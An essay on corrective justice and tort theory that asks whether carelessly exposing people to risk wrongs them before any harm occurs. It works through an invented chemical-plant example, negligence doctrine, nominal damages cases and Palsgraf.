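# Wrongful risk without resulting harm in corrective justice and tort theory

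## The question, and the legal terms it needs

Tort law deals with civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the person wronged can sue. Torts include battery, defamation, trespass and negligence. Negligence, which produces the most litigation, is the tort of injuring someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. A negligence claim succeeds only if the claimant has suffered actual damage. A driver who runs a red light and misses a pedestrian by an inch may have to pay a fine, but the pedestrian cannot sue him in negligence over the danger alone. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, call this rule the harm requirement. It holds throughout the common law world, the countries whose legal systems descend from England's. Adar and Perry add that harm is also a key element of fault-based liability in France and Germany. Philosophers and lawyers disagree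 about whether the driver has still wronged the pedestrian, and whether he owes the pedestrian anything for it.

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. A chemical plant carelessly releases a substance that gives each of its 1,000 neighbours an extra 1% chance of a serious disease. The disease would cost each person who gets it $1 million, counting medical bills, lost wages and a sum for suffering. It takes years to appear, and nobody is ill yet. Each neighbour faces an expected loss of $10,000, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability (0.01 × $1,000,000). The expected loss for the whole neighbourhood is $10 million. About ten people are likely to fall ill because of the release, but nobody can yet tell who they will be.

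Each neighbour has a 99 in 100 chance of escaping harm, but the plant's managers can be all but certain that they will hurt somebody. If the neighbours' chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 escape is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Each neighbour now bears an unmaterialized risk, which is a chance of harm that has not, or not yet, led to that harm. Roughly 990 of them will never suffer the harm.

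### Four questions about the plant

Someone who feels that the neighbours must have a claim, or that nothing has happened to them yet, is usually answering several questions at once. It helps to separate four: Was it wrong to impose the risk? Did it wrong each neighbour? Is the risk itself a harm? Should a neighbour have a legal claim, and for what? Moving from one answer to the next requires further argument.

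Whether the plant acted wrongly depends on what its managers knew or could have found out, and on how much trouble a safer process would have been. In the example, they were careless, so few people would defend them. But conduct can be wrong without giving any particular person a complaint. A factory that files its emissions report late breaks a rule made for everyone's benefit, and the regulator can fine it, but the man across the street has no grievance of his own.

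If the plant wronged each neighbour, then each has a grievance of her own over something the plant did to her. Other torts also distinguish between acting wrongly and wronging a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives the example of a person who buys a forged artwork because of a lie the seller told somebody else. The seller lied and the buyer lost money, but the buyer cannot sue for fraud because the seller did not lie to him.

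Harm depends on how well or badly off the neighbours are. Some of them may already have suffered indirectly. A man who cannot sleep for worry, or who pays for a yearly scan, has lost something even if he never gets the disease. Adar and Perry distinguish such losses from the idea that the risk itself is a loss. The pure case is a neighbour who never hears of the release and never falls ill, but whose odds were worse for some years. The question is whether having worse odds made her worse off. If it did, the plant has harmed a thousand people, and if not, it has so far harmed none.

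A person can be wronged without having a legal claim. A friend who forgets a lunch appointment wrongs whoever sat waiting, but no court will hear the case. Someone can also think the neighbours are unharmed and still believe they should be able to make the plant stop. The words "and for what" therefore matter. The neighbours might ask for an order to stop the release, a token dollar, $10,000 today, or a guarantee of $1 million if they fall ill, and a good reason for granting one of these may not be a reason for granting another.

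### What a plaintiff has to prove

The plaintiff (in England today, the claimant) is the person who sues, and the defendant is the person she sues. She brings the case herself, whereas the state prosecutes crimes, and she has to show only that each element of the tort is more likely than not. American courts usually count four elements in negligence: duty, breach, damage and causation.

The defendant must owe the plaintiff a duty of care. Adar and Perry understand this as a duty to keep the risk to the other person reasonable, by noticing foreseeable dangers and taking reasonable precautions against them. They think common descriptions are careless because they make it sound like a duty not to injure people. The wording matters a great deal for the neighbours. If the plant's duty was not to expose them to unreasonable risk, it broke that duty to all of them on the day of the release, whereas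 under a duty not to injure them it has broken no duty to anyone who is still healthy.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and courts measure it by what a reasonable person would have done. In the leading English case, a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself, tried to make it safer, and made it more dangerous. The fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable. So the plant's managers could not escape liability by showing that they had honestly tried to be careful.

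Damage means an actual injury or loss of a kind that the law of negligence covers, and causation means that the defendant's carelessness brought it about. The causation requirement can defeat claims even by people who are already ill. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, by Handfield and Pisciotta, describes a hypothetical defendant whose carcinogen adds a 5% chance of cancer to the 10% chance that people run anyway. The defendant has probably caused a third of the cancers in the exposed group, but no single patient can show that the carcinogen probably caused hers. The same would happen around the plant if the disease had a background rate of 2%. About thirty neighbours would fall ill, ten of them because of the release, and the chance that the release caused any one neighbour's illness would be one in three.

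On the day of the release, there is a duty and a breach, but no damage or causation. Lawyers call a tort "completed" when all its elements are present, including damage where the tort requires it. Negligence does require damage, under a rule that dates from the English courts of the early nineteenth century. In the UK Supreme Court's *Khan v Meadows* (2021), Lord Hodge and Lord Sales set out six questions for a negligence claim, the first of which is whether the harm complained of is actionable. A healthy neighbour would have difficulty with that question, because her claim has to identify a harm and she can point only to a risk.

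The same judgment shows how closely courts tie a duty to a particular danger. A doctor had carelessly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. The woman later had a son with haemophilia and also, for unrelated reasons, autism, and she would have ended the pregnancy had she known of the haemophilia. The doctor had to pay the extra costs of the haemophilia and none of the costs of the autism, because her duty had concerned only the danger that the woman had come to ask about. (Lord Burrows agreed with the result but found the six steps unnecessary, and used seven questions of his own.)

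### Rights, losses and two kinds of duty

Infringing someone's right and causing her a loss can each happen without the other. Suppose a careless ship's captain wrecks the only bridge to an island. The island's shops lose customers, but the law of negligence normally gives the shopkeepers nothing, because they do not own the bridge and the captain has infringed no right of theirs. If a stranger walks across a field without permission and leaves no trace, the owner can sue for trespass even though she has lost nothing. Such a tort is actionable *per se*, which means that the claimant must prove the infringement but not a loss. Battery and false imprisonment are also actionable *per se*, but negligence requires proof of loss.

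Lawyers also distinguish the primary duty not to wrong someone from the secondary duty to put matters right after doing so. The plant had a primary duty to take care. If its carelessness makes a neighbour ill, it has a secondary duty to compensate the neighbour for the illness. The legal half of the puzzle is whether a breach of the primary duty creates any secondary duty while everyone is still healthy and, if so, what the plant would have to do to fulfil it.

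### What a court can order

Damages are money that a court orders the defendant to pay the plaintiff. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys is in contempt. In May 2026 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes systematic statements of American law, approved the remedies volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The volume covers all the remedies below except risk-based damages, which are a proposal.

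| Remedy | What it is for | What it would mean for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | Putting the plaintiff, as far as money can, where she would have been without the wrong | $1 million to each neighbour who falls ill |
| Nominal damages | Marking the infringement of a right where the plaintiff proves no loss | A token sum to each neighbour, if exposure alone infringes a right |
| Punitive damages | Punishing and deterring outrageous conduct | An extra sum, if the managers knew of the danger and ignored it |
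| Disgorgement (restitution of profits) | Taking from the defendant what he gained by the wrong | Whatever the plant saved by leaving out a precaution |
| Risk-based damages | Charging the defendant for the expected harm | $10,000 to each neighbour now |
| Injunction | Stopping a wrong that is under way | An order to end the release |
| Precautionary injunction | Preventing a wrong that the plaintiff fears | An order before the release begins |

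In ordinary negligence cases, the remedy is nearly always compensation. Adar and Perry describe nominal, punitive and disgorgement damages as uncommon or unavailable in these cases. Punitive damages are very rare in any tort case outside the United States.

Compensation later and risk-based damages now would cost the plant about the same, $10 million, provided that every sick neighbour can prove her case, but the money would go to different people. Under compensation, about ten people would receive $1 million each. Under risk-based damages, a thousand people would receive $10,000 each, and those who become ill would each be left $990,000 short unless they had used the money to insure themselves. Neighbours who wait for compensation also risk finding that the company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay court-awarded damages, by the time the disease appears.

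An injunction avoids the problem of who gets what because it protects everyone at once. An older name for a precautionary injunction is *quia timet*, Latin for "because he fears". According to Capper (2025), in *“Newcomer” Injunctions*, courts deciding whether to grant one have stressed how likely the wrong is and how much damage it would probably do. These injunctions suit negligence poorly because the wrong is not complete until someone is hurt, so the plaintiff has to show that harm is coming. Adar and Perry, who take the test to be a high probability of harm, report an absence of cases in which courts have used such injunctions against negligence. A neighbour who sues for herself can show only a 1% probability that she will fall ill, even though somebody in the group almost certainly will.

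### Corrective and distributive justice

Much of the argument over these remedies uses a distinction that Aristotle drew in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Distributive justice concerns the sharing of goods among people according to some standard of merit. The ratio between two people's shares should match the ratio between their merits, a proportion that Aristotle calls geometrical. He reports that democrats took the standard to be free status, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence. Corrective justice concerns what has passed between two people, regardless of merit. Whether a good man has defrauded a bad one or the reverse, the judge treats them as equals and looks only at the injury. If each begins with ten and one takes two from the other, they hold twelve and eight, and the judge moves the two back. Aristotle calls this proportion arithmetical. He applies it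 to wounding and killing as well, while granting that "gain" is not quite the word for what an assailant gets. The plant presents the opposite difficulty, since it may well have gained by saving on precautions, but no neighbour has yet been hurt.

Economic theories of tort treat liability as a way to get people to spend the right amount on safety, rather than as a way to restore something between two people. Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner developed this approach in American legal scholarship from the 1960s on. A society that allows cars and factories has accepted that they will injure some people, and the aim is to prevent the injuries that cost less to prevent than to suffer. For Posner, the plant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it removed. With $10 million at stake, it should have bought a filter for $2 million. If the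 only filter cost $15 million, the plant was right not to buy it and owes the sick nothing. Under strict liability, the rival economic proposal associated with Calabresi, the plant pays for all the illness it causes, however careful it was, so it has its own reason to work out which filters are worth buying. Both rules aim to influence what people do next, and both treat past injuries as costs that nobody can recover. Posner therefore needs a separate explanation of why the money should go to the injured neighbour. He says that she would not bother to sue without the prospect of payment.

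## Rights protected without proof of loss: from Ashby v White (1703) to nominal damages today

Negligence requires proof of damage partly because it grew out of the action on the case, in which plaintiffs usually had to prove damage. In medieval and early modern England, a plaintiff began a lawsuit with a writ, a royal order that started a particular kind of action, and had to meet that writ's requirements. Trespass covered direct and forcible interference with a person, land or goods, and the plaintiff had to prove only the interference. The action on the case covered wrongs that did their harm less directly. Lawyers gave the example of a man who throws a log into the road. If the log hits a passer-by, the man has committed a trespass, but if it lies there until somebody trips over it, the person who trips has to sue on the case.

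Requiring damage made some sense in the second situation. Unlike a blow, which has an obvious victim at once, a log in the road endangers everyone who walks that way, so there is no obvious plaintiff until somebody falls.

Parliament abolished the writs in the nineteenth century, but English judges still use the distinction. Lord Dyson called it "elementary" in the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011). He said that false imprisonment and the other torts descended from trespass are actionable *per se*, whereas negligence is the standard example of an action on the case, in which damage is "the essence of the wrong".

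### The voter at Aylesbury

The best-known attempt to bring an action on the case without proving damage, *Ashby v White*, arose from an election. An earlier election dispute, *Barnardiston v Soame* (1674 to 1689), had raised the same issue. Sharwood thinks that lawyers in that dispute probably examined more closely than at any other time whether wrongful injury is enough for a remedy. Barnardiston's counsel could point to malice, falsehood and expense, but Matthew Ashby had less to show. According to British History Online's *The first parliament of Queen Anne*, which reproduces an account printed in 1742, William White, the constable of Aylesbury, refused to admit Ashby's vote at the election of the borough's members of Parliament. The refusal cost Ashby no money, and the candidates he favoured won anyway.

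Three of the four judges rejected Ashby's claim in *Ashby v White* (1703). One of them, Powell, thought that an action on the case could not succeed because Ashby had suffered no hurt or damage. Chief Justice Holt dissented, saying that if Ashby had a right to vote, he must have a remedy for its violation. He answered Powell that "every injury imports a damage", even one that does not cost the victim a farthing. By "injury" Holt meant the violation of a right. His examples were a slander that loses a man no money, a cuff on the ear that needs no ointment, and a stranger who rides across a field without harming it. The cuff and the ride were both trespasses, so Holt was extending the rule for trespass to the action on the case.

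Holt also had to answer an objection about jurisdiction, since the House of Commons claimed the power to decide disputed elections. *Records of Judicial Cases (1691-1710)* prints his reply that nobody was disputing the election, and that if a man injured in one sort of right has a good action, a man injured in another should have one too. Some feared that every rejected voter would now sue, but Holt answered that more wrongs ought to mean more lawsuits. The House of Lords reversed the decision in 1704, and Ashby won.

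American courts and scholars often cite *Ashby* for the principle that every right must have a remedy. Chief Justice Marshall relied on that principle in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the foundation of judicial review in the United States. *The Myth of Ashby v. White* (Sampsell-Jones 2024) argues that the accepted account of what the case decided is wrong. Later English judges did not always follow Holt. In *Watkins v Home Office* (2006), prison officers had opened a prisoner's legal letters in bad faith. The House of Lords held that he could not sue for misfeasance in public office, the tort of deliberately abusing official power, without proof of material damage.

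Holt argued that a right needs a remedy and that violating a right counts as damage whether or not the victim is worse off. Neither claim establishes which rights people have. In Ashby's case, it was plain that he had a right to vote and that White denied it. But the neighbours of the chemical plant could use Holt's argument only after showing that they had a right not to be put at risk, which is the point in dispute.

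### Torts actionable *per se*

Most of the torts that need no proof of loss descend from trespass. Each protects a fairly definite interest.

| Tort | What the defendant does | Interest protected |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to land | Enters land without permission | Control over who comes onto the land |
| Trespass to goods | Interferes directly with someone's belongings | Possession of the goods |
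| Battery | Touches someone without consent or other justification | Control over one's own body |
| False imprisonment | Confines someone without lawful authority | Freedom to leave |
| Assault | Makes someone expect an immediate unlawful contact | Freedom from that expectation |
| Libel, and some kinds of slander | Publishes a defamatory statement | Reputation |

American courts, however, usually require some damage to the goods, or a real loss of their use, for a claim of trespass to goods. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires defamation claimants to show that the statement has caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to, so English libel is no longer a good example of a tort that needs no proof of loss.

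### Assault

Assault looks like the best precedent for a claim by someone who was endangered but not hurt, because it doesn't require contact. The usual starting point is a case from 1348, in which a man who wanted wine at night beat on a tavern door with a hatchet. When the tavern-keeper's wife put her head out of the window and told him to stop, he swung at her and missed. The court awarded damages although he had not touched her.

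The modern tort of assault requires the defendant to act intentionally and the victim to expect immediate contact. The victim does not have to be frightened, so a drunk who swings at a boxer assaults him even if the boxer knows he can duck. But the victim does have to notice the threat. A man who fires a rifle at a sleeping woman, misses by an inch, and leaves without waking her has put her in extreme danger but has not assaulted her. If he instead points an unloaded pistol at someone who believes it is loaded, she can sue, even though the pistol put her in no danger.

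The two examples make it hard to treat assault as a tort of imposing risk. What the defendant has to bring about is a state of mind, and he has brought it about completely by the time the blow misses. The pedestrian whom the careless driver missed may well have expected the car to hit her, but the driver did not intend to hit or frighten her. The plant's neighbours are further away still, because nobody meant to alarm them and some of them never hear of the release. (One could reply that it is odd to protect the woman facing an empty pistol and not the sleeper. That may be a good reason for changing the law, but assault as it stands gives the sleeper nothing.)

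### What a token sum is for

Courts have used nominal damages, typically £1 or $1, both retrospectively, to mark a violation that is over, and prospectively, to settle who has a right so that the defendant cannot go on infringing it. The prospective use matters for land because a person who openly uses or occupies someone else's land for long enough can acquire a right over it, or even ownership of it. An owner can protect against this by suing over the first harmless crossing.

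Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired farming couple in Wisconsin, had already lost property worth more than $10,000 to neighbours through adverse possession. In February 1994, Steenberg Homes wanted to deliver a mobile home to another neighbour. The private road had a sharp curve and up to seven feet of snow, and the easier route ran across the Jacques' field. The Jacques refused several times. When the assistant manager asked how much money it would take, Mr Jacque said it was not a question of money. The company's employees cut a path through the snow on the field and hauled the home across. The sheriff's department issued a $30 citation.

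The jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge struck out the $100,000 because Wisconsin did not allow punitive damages without compensatory ones. The rule was based on the view that society has little interest in deterring conduct that is unlawful but harmless. In *Harvey F. Jacque and Lois C. Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc* (1997), Justice Bablitch, writing for the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, restored the award. He reasoned that a right to exclude others has no practical meaning unless the state protects it, and that without a serious penalty, Steenberg could treat $30 as the price of a short cut and trespass again. He also reasoned that landowners who lost confidence in the courts might try to enforce their rights themselves.

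Bablitch said that "actual harm" occurs in every intentional trespass, and that courts award the dollar to recognise a harm nobody can measure in money. This is close to Holt's second point, since both judges counted the infringement itself as damage.

*Lumba* applied the same idea to claimants who would have been no better off had the defendant behaved lawfully. Between April 2006 and September 2008, the British Home Secretary's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation, but officials applied a secret policy of detaining nearly all of them. The lower courts found that officials would have detained two of these prisoners, Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty, even under the published policy, because of the risk that they would abscond or reoffend. The government argued that this made their detention lawful.

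The majority of the UK Supreme Court disagreed. False imprisonment requires a detention and the absence of lawful authority for it, and it is no defence that officials could have detained the person lawfully. Lord Dyson noted that a person can sue even if he did not know he was confined. But since the two men would have been in detention anyway, they had lost nothing, and each received £1. The majority refused to add a further sum to mark the importance of the right, and all nine judges refused exemplary (punitive) damages. Three judges thought there was no false imprisonment, and three others thought £1 was too little, so only three accepted both the finding of liability and the £1 award. Two months later, the UK Supreme Court (2011) took the same approach to a prisoner whose detention officials had failed to review as required. It held that he had a claim, but that the damages would be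 nominal if the reviews would have left him in detention.

In the United States, the question reached the Supreme Court as a dispute over when federal courts may hear a case. Under Article III of the Constitution, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the court can redress. Chike Uzuegbunam, a student at a public college in Georgia, obtained a permit to speak about his religion in a designated campus speech zone. A campus police officer stopped him because of complaints and threatened him with discipline. Another student, Joseph Bradford, then decided not to speak. Both sued, and the college dropped its policy, which left only their request for nominal damages. The lower courts dismissed the case.

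In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Uzuegbunam could continue his suit for nominal damages. Justice Thomas relied on the practice of common law courts, which had often awarded nominal damages, reasoning that every legal injury causes damage. He held that a dollar is partial redress for "a completed violation of a legal right". Chief Justice Roberts dissented, objecting that the majority had found no case in which a plaintiff sought only nominal damages for a past injury, and that a judge who awards a dollar and changes nothing else is giving an advisory opinion.

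The decision changed less than Roberts feared. The ALI Adviser, a site on the work of the American Law Institute, notes that nearly all the lower federal courts had followed this rule until one departed from it in 2017. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) adds that a plaintiff must still show an injury in fact, and that a bare violation counts as such an injury for only some rights.

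### Whether the analogy reaches risk

Under these cases, a healthy neighbour of the plant does not have to be poorer or sicker to have been wronged. She does not even have to have noticed, since a man can sue for a confinement he knew nothing about. The worry about Steenberg's $30 also applies to the plant, which may find it cheaper to endanger people than to buy a filter. Adar and Perry would make negligence actionable *per se*, with nominal damages among the remedies.

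These cases are difficult to extend to risk without harm because Steenberg crossed the owner's field and the Home Secretary detained the claimant, whereas a driver who misses a pedestrian does not touch her. Arthur Ripstein explains the harmless trespass as a use of something that was the owner's to control, and Robert Stevens explains it as the infringement of a right that exists apart from any loss. On either account, something had already happened to the plaintiff or her property, and nothing later could undo it.

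The plant's substance presumably reached its neighbours' gardens and lungs, but this contact helps them less than it may seem to. English law now treats careless contact with a person as a matter for negligence, so they could not sue for battery. American courts have also hesitated to apply the ordinary rule of trespass to pollution. In *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985), microscopic particles from a copper smelter had settled on a family's land. The Supreme Court of Washington accepted that such particles could be a trespass but required proof of actual and substantial damage, because otherwise every landowner within a hundred miles of a factory could sue, a result Holt would have accepted.

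Even where contact gives a claim, the claim is for the contact rather than the risk. Suppose a second plant stores explosives so carelessly that each neighbour has a 1% chance of an injury as bad as the disease, the same risk that the first plant's neighbours bore. The explosives never go off, and nothing leaves the site. Suppose a third plant releases a harmless dust that settles on its neighbours' lawns. If contact is what matters, the people with dust on their lawns have a better claim than the people who lived beside the explosives. That result makes sense for a rule about who may enter land, but it is strange if the rule is meant to address danger.

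The Jacques' right also differs in kind from a right against risk, because they could refuse permission for any reason or none. Nobody can have that sort of veto over risk, because every car on the road slightly endangers other people. A right against risk would have to be a right against *unreasonable* risk, and a court would have to weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it to decide whether anyone had infringed the right. This objection is weaker than the one about contact, because judges already do that weighing in every negligence case. In *Lumba*, too, the wrong depended on how officials had reached their decision, since a detention under the published policy would have been lawful.

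Even if the analogy succeeded, the thousand neighbours would receive only $1 each, or $1,000 in total, against an expected loss of $10 million. The $100,000 in *Jacque* was punishment for deliberate defiance, and *Lumba* rules out a larger sum based only on the importance of the right. Nothing in these cases supports paying each neighbour the $10,000 at which her risk is valued.

Bradford, the student who kept quiet, comes closest in the three cases to having only been put at risk. The college had not enforced its policy against him. The Supreme Court left his claim for the trial court to decide, and said that he could have nominal damages only if he had suffered a past, completed injury. The neighbours would face the same test, and the result would depend on whether the plant had a duty not to endanger them or only a duty not to injure them. Trespass cannot settle which duty the plant had,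 because the landowner's right was never in doubt.

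## Why negligence needs an injured victim: from the nineteenth century to Palsgraf and its critics

While the tort of negligence was taking shape, lawyers had little reason to ask whether the duty of care forbids endangering people or only injuring them, because the people who sued were already hurt. Negligence first appears as a separate tort in English law reports of the early nineteenth century. As Adar and Perry recount, the plaintiffs in these reports complained that the defendant had done something so carelessly and unskilfully that harm followed. They were suing on the case, a form of action that required them to allege damage. Judges went on to develop the standard of the reasonable man and limits on how remote the damage could be, but they kept the requirement of damage. In 1903 the US Supreme Court wrote that "causing harm by negligence is a tort", relying on a treatise by the English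 jurist Sir Frederick Pollock.

This history explains the harm requirement better than it justifies it, because the requirement came with a form of action that no longer exists. Anyone who defends the requirement today needs a reason that doesn't depend on the writ system.

Because damage is an element of negligence, a claim "accrues", or comes into existence, only when the damage occurs. Adar and Perry cite the Supreme Court of Oregon, which held in 2008 that a smoker had no claim against a tobacco company until she had suffered an "actual loss". The time limit for suing usually starts when the claim accrues. Suppose the limit is three years and the disease around the chemical plant takes twenty years to appear. If each neighbour's only claim accrued at the release, her time to sue would run out seventeen years before she fell ill, unless the law made an exception for injuries that appear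 late. Under the harm requirement, the three years start when she falls ill.

The rule that stops her from suing while she is healthy therefore preserves her right to sue when she is sick. It also leaves the plant open to lawsuits for decades, and by the time someone sues, witnesses may have died and the company may have closed. A reformer who wants to let healthy neighbours sue has to say whether they could sue again if they later became ill.

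### Negligence in the air

Pollock's treatise also contains the sentence "Proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." A plaintiff cannot win by showing only that the defendant was careless; she must connect his carelessness to herself. But the sentence does not specify the connection, which might require that he endangered her or only that he injured her.

*Negligence in the Air* (Hurd and Moore 2002) traces the idea that the danger has to match the injury to English cases about breaches of statute. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had ignored an Act that required separate pens for animals on board. A storm washed the plaintiff's sheep into the sea, which pens might have prevented. The plaintiff lost because Parliament's purpose in requiring pens was to stop the spread of disease. In 1909 the American law professor Joseph Bingham proposed applying the same reasoning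 to all negligence. He argued that every duty in tort exists to prevent certain harms to certain people, so a court should ask whether this plaintiff and this harm were among them. Benjamin Cardozo, a New York judge, took part in a discussion of a draft along these lines for the first *Restatement* of tort law in 1926, and two years later he had the chance to apply the idea in *Palsgraf*.

Helen Palsgraf had bought a ticket and was standing on a platform of the Long Island Railroad when two men ran to catch a train that was already moving. One got on safely, but the other, who was carrying a package, jumped aboard and looked as if he might fall. A guard on the train reached out to help him, a guard on the platform pushed him from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper, and full of fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over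 some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit Mrs Palsgraf.

The jury found for Palsgraf, and a divided appeal court upheld the verdict. The New York Court of Appeals reversed it by four votes to three in *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. Co* (1928).

Cardozo, by then chief judge, wrote for the majority. He allowed that the guards might have wronged the man with the package by endangering his property, though he doubted even that. But they had no reason to see a parcel wrapped in newspaper as a danger to a woman standing far away, so they had not been negligent in relation to her. He gave the example of driving at reckless speed through a crowded street, which is wrongful in relation to other travellers because anyone can see the danger to them. The same driving on a race course would not be wrongful. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Mrs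 Palsgraf therefore had to show a wrong to herself, not just to somebody else.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty to avoid acts that unreasonably threaten the safety of others. On his view, a person who breaks this duty wrongs anyone he injures, including people nobody would have thought were in danger. So for Andrews too, Mrs Palsgraf was suing for a wrong to herself.

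Andrews then needed another way to limit liability, and he used proximate cause, the rule that a defendant pays only for consequences closely enough connected to what he did. He admitted that courts draw this line for reasons of convenience, policy and a rough sense of justice, and he called it "practical politics". Under New York's rule about fires, if a careless railroad set fire to a man's haystack and the fire spread to his house and his neighbour's, the man could recover but his neighbour could not. In this case the explosion had followed at once and Mrs Palsgraf had stood, by his guess, 25 or 30 feet away, so he would have let the verdict stand.

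Palsgraf asked the court to rehear the case, and the judges refused in a short order, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928). They said that even if she had stood nearer to the explosion than Cardozo supposed, nobody could reasonably have foreseen that a falling package, not known to contain explosives, would injure her there.

### Two readings of the duty of care

Mrs Palsgraf was injured, though on Cardozo's view nobody had foreseeably endangered her, whereas the plant has foreseeably endangered the neighbours without injuring them. So neither judge had to decide whether danger alone can wrong someone. Their opinions contain support for two different accounts of what a duty of care requires.

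On the risk reading, the plant has a duty not to expose another person to unreasonable risk, and it has already broken that duty to all 1,000 neighbours. On the injury reading, the duty is not to injure another person through carelessness, so the plant breaks it only to the ten or so people whom the release makes ill. The plant came close to wronging the other neighbours but did not wrong them.

Cardozo's remark about the crowded street favours the risk reading, since the driver there has not hit anyone. So does his statement that a plaintiff must show enough apparent danger to himself "to entitle him to be protected against the doing of it". If the neighbours were entitled to protection against the release itself, the plant violated that entitlement when it released the substance. But in the same passage Cardozo described the right at stake as one against interference with bodily security,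 and he wrote that negligence is not a tort "unless it results in the commission of a wrong", which treats the wrong as a possible result of the carelessness.

Andrews came closest to discussing the pedestrian whom the driver misses. Anyone who drives recklessly down Broadway is negligent, he said, whether he hits an approaching car or misses it by an inch. The driving is wrong in itself, and wrongs both the people within the radius of danger and the public at large. This gives the neighbours only limited support, because a wrong to the whole public is typically a matter for a regulator, and when Andrews turned to who may sue, he described a relationship between the wrongdoer and "those whom he does in fact injure". Cardozo's opinion is more useful to the healthy neighbours, even though he ruled against Mrs Palsgraf and Andrews would have let her recover, because Cardozo's duty runs to each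 person in foreseeable danger, including each neighbour.

Hurd and Moore assign the risk reading to Cardozo and the injury reading to Andrews. They are right about each judge's main argument, but they pass over the sentences that support the other reading.

The standard list of elements doesn't settle the matter either. It separates breach from damage and causation, which would be odd if a person could breach the duty only by causing damage. But if a breach already wrongs the person endangered, it is odd that the law gives her no remedy. Adar and Perry regard this as a contradiction within the tort, while John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky avoid it by adopting the injury reading.

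Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, separates wrongful conduct from liability. He calls conduct tortious if it is foreseeably inconsistent with other people's equal freedom. But he argues that nobody is liable, however dangerous the conduct, until it has invaded someone's rights or is about to. For most torts, an invasion of rights means actual harm to a person or her property. He would let a court forbid conduct before it injures anyone, but only if the injury is imminent.

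The third *Restatement* presumes a duty of care whenever a person's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, though Stapleton (2009) objects that it never defines what creating a risk means. This presumption does not establish the risk reading, because the conduct that gives rise to a duty need not be what the duty forbids. For example, someone who keeps a dog may have a duty not to let it bite people, but that does not mean they have a duty not to keep a dog.

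### Hurd and Moore's attack

If a duty of care concerns particular dangers to particular people, it seems natural to let a plaintiff recover only for an injury that belonged to those dangers. Lawyers call this the harm-within-the-risk test. The first *Restatement* illustrated it with a person who gives a child a loaded revolver to carry. The child drops the gun, which crushes one bystander's foot and goes off, wounding another. The person who handed it over is liable to the bystander who was shot but not to the one whose foot was crushed, because the danger of a shooting made it careless to give a child the gun. According to Zipursky (2009), the drafters of the third *Restatement* played down foreseeability in deciding whether there is a duty and made a test of this kind part of proximate cause. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it made the careless doctor pay for a child's haemophilia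 but not for his autism.

Hurd and Moore argue that the test is incoherent because it requires a court to pick out the risk that made the conduct negligent, and usually no single risk did. They start from the comparison of costs that Posner uses, which Judge Learned Hand had stated as a formula in 1947. Properly applied, the formula adds up every harm that the precaution might have prevented, and the conduct is negligent because of that total.

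In the chemical plant example, no single neighbour's expected loss of $10,000 would justify the $2 million filter, so if a risk has to be sufficient by itself, the plant was negligent toward nobody. No single neighbour's risk is necessary either, since the total without her would still be $9.99 million. To include her, the test has to count any risk that is a needed part of some sufficient group. Her risk then counts, because 201 neighbours together justify the filter and 200 do not. But almost any other risk also counts, however slight, since one can nearly always find a group whose total exceeds the cost of the precaution only when that risk is added. Hurd and Moore conclude that the test excludes nothing, because every harm the plant causes will be within the risk.

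Hurd and Moore's other objection is that the same danger can be truly described in different ways, which lead to different results. Suppose a man carelessly winds someone's antique clock too tight, and a passing driver, distracted by the sight through the window, runs into the clock owner's car. The damage to the car is within the danger if the danger was "damage to the owner's property", but not if it was "damage to the clock". Hurd and Moore think that judges choose whichever description gives the result they already favour.

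Hurd and Moore also deny that fairness requires the test. The legal scholar Warren Seavey had said that the owner of a vicious dog should not be strictly liable when it clumsily knocks someone over, because the danger was that it would bite. Hurd and Moore answer that an owner who knows he should restrain the dog, and doesn't, can hardly complain about paying for whatever else it does. The leash he already needed would have prevented the fall without any further precaution.

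The best reply is to use the total to decide whether the conduct was careless, and to decide who can complain of it by asking how much of the carelessness would remain if a particular danger were absent. Without the danger of shooting, the adult has given a child a heavy piece of metal to carry, which is no worse than giving him a saucepan. The bystander with the crushed foot bore a risk that everyone has to accept from children carrying things. The adult's lack of a good excuse makes him an unsympathetic defendant, but it does not give this bystander a complaint about the gun. The question also gives a sensible answer for the plant, because the release would not have been careless without the danger of disease, and all the neighbours share that danger.

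This reply is weaker against the problem of description, because a court must still specify which danger it is imagining to be absent. The reason for the duty sometimes settles this, as it did in the haemophilia case. Where it does not, Hurd and Moore's suspicion of the judges is reasonable.

Hurd and Moore's first objection is also weaker against Cardozo than they suppose. They accept that only dangers a defendant could have known about belong in the total. If nothing warned the guards of an explosion, the danger to Mrs Palsgraf was never in the total. If one replies that any parcel might contain explosives, the dispute is over how small a chance a reasonable person may ignore, which is a question about foreseeability. Hurd and Moore dislike a simple cut-off for small chances because it would excuse someone who ran a tiny risk of an enormous harm for no reason.

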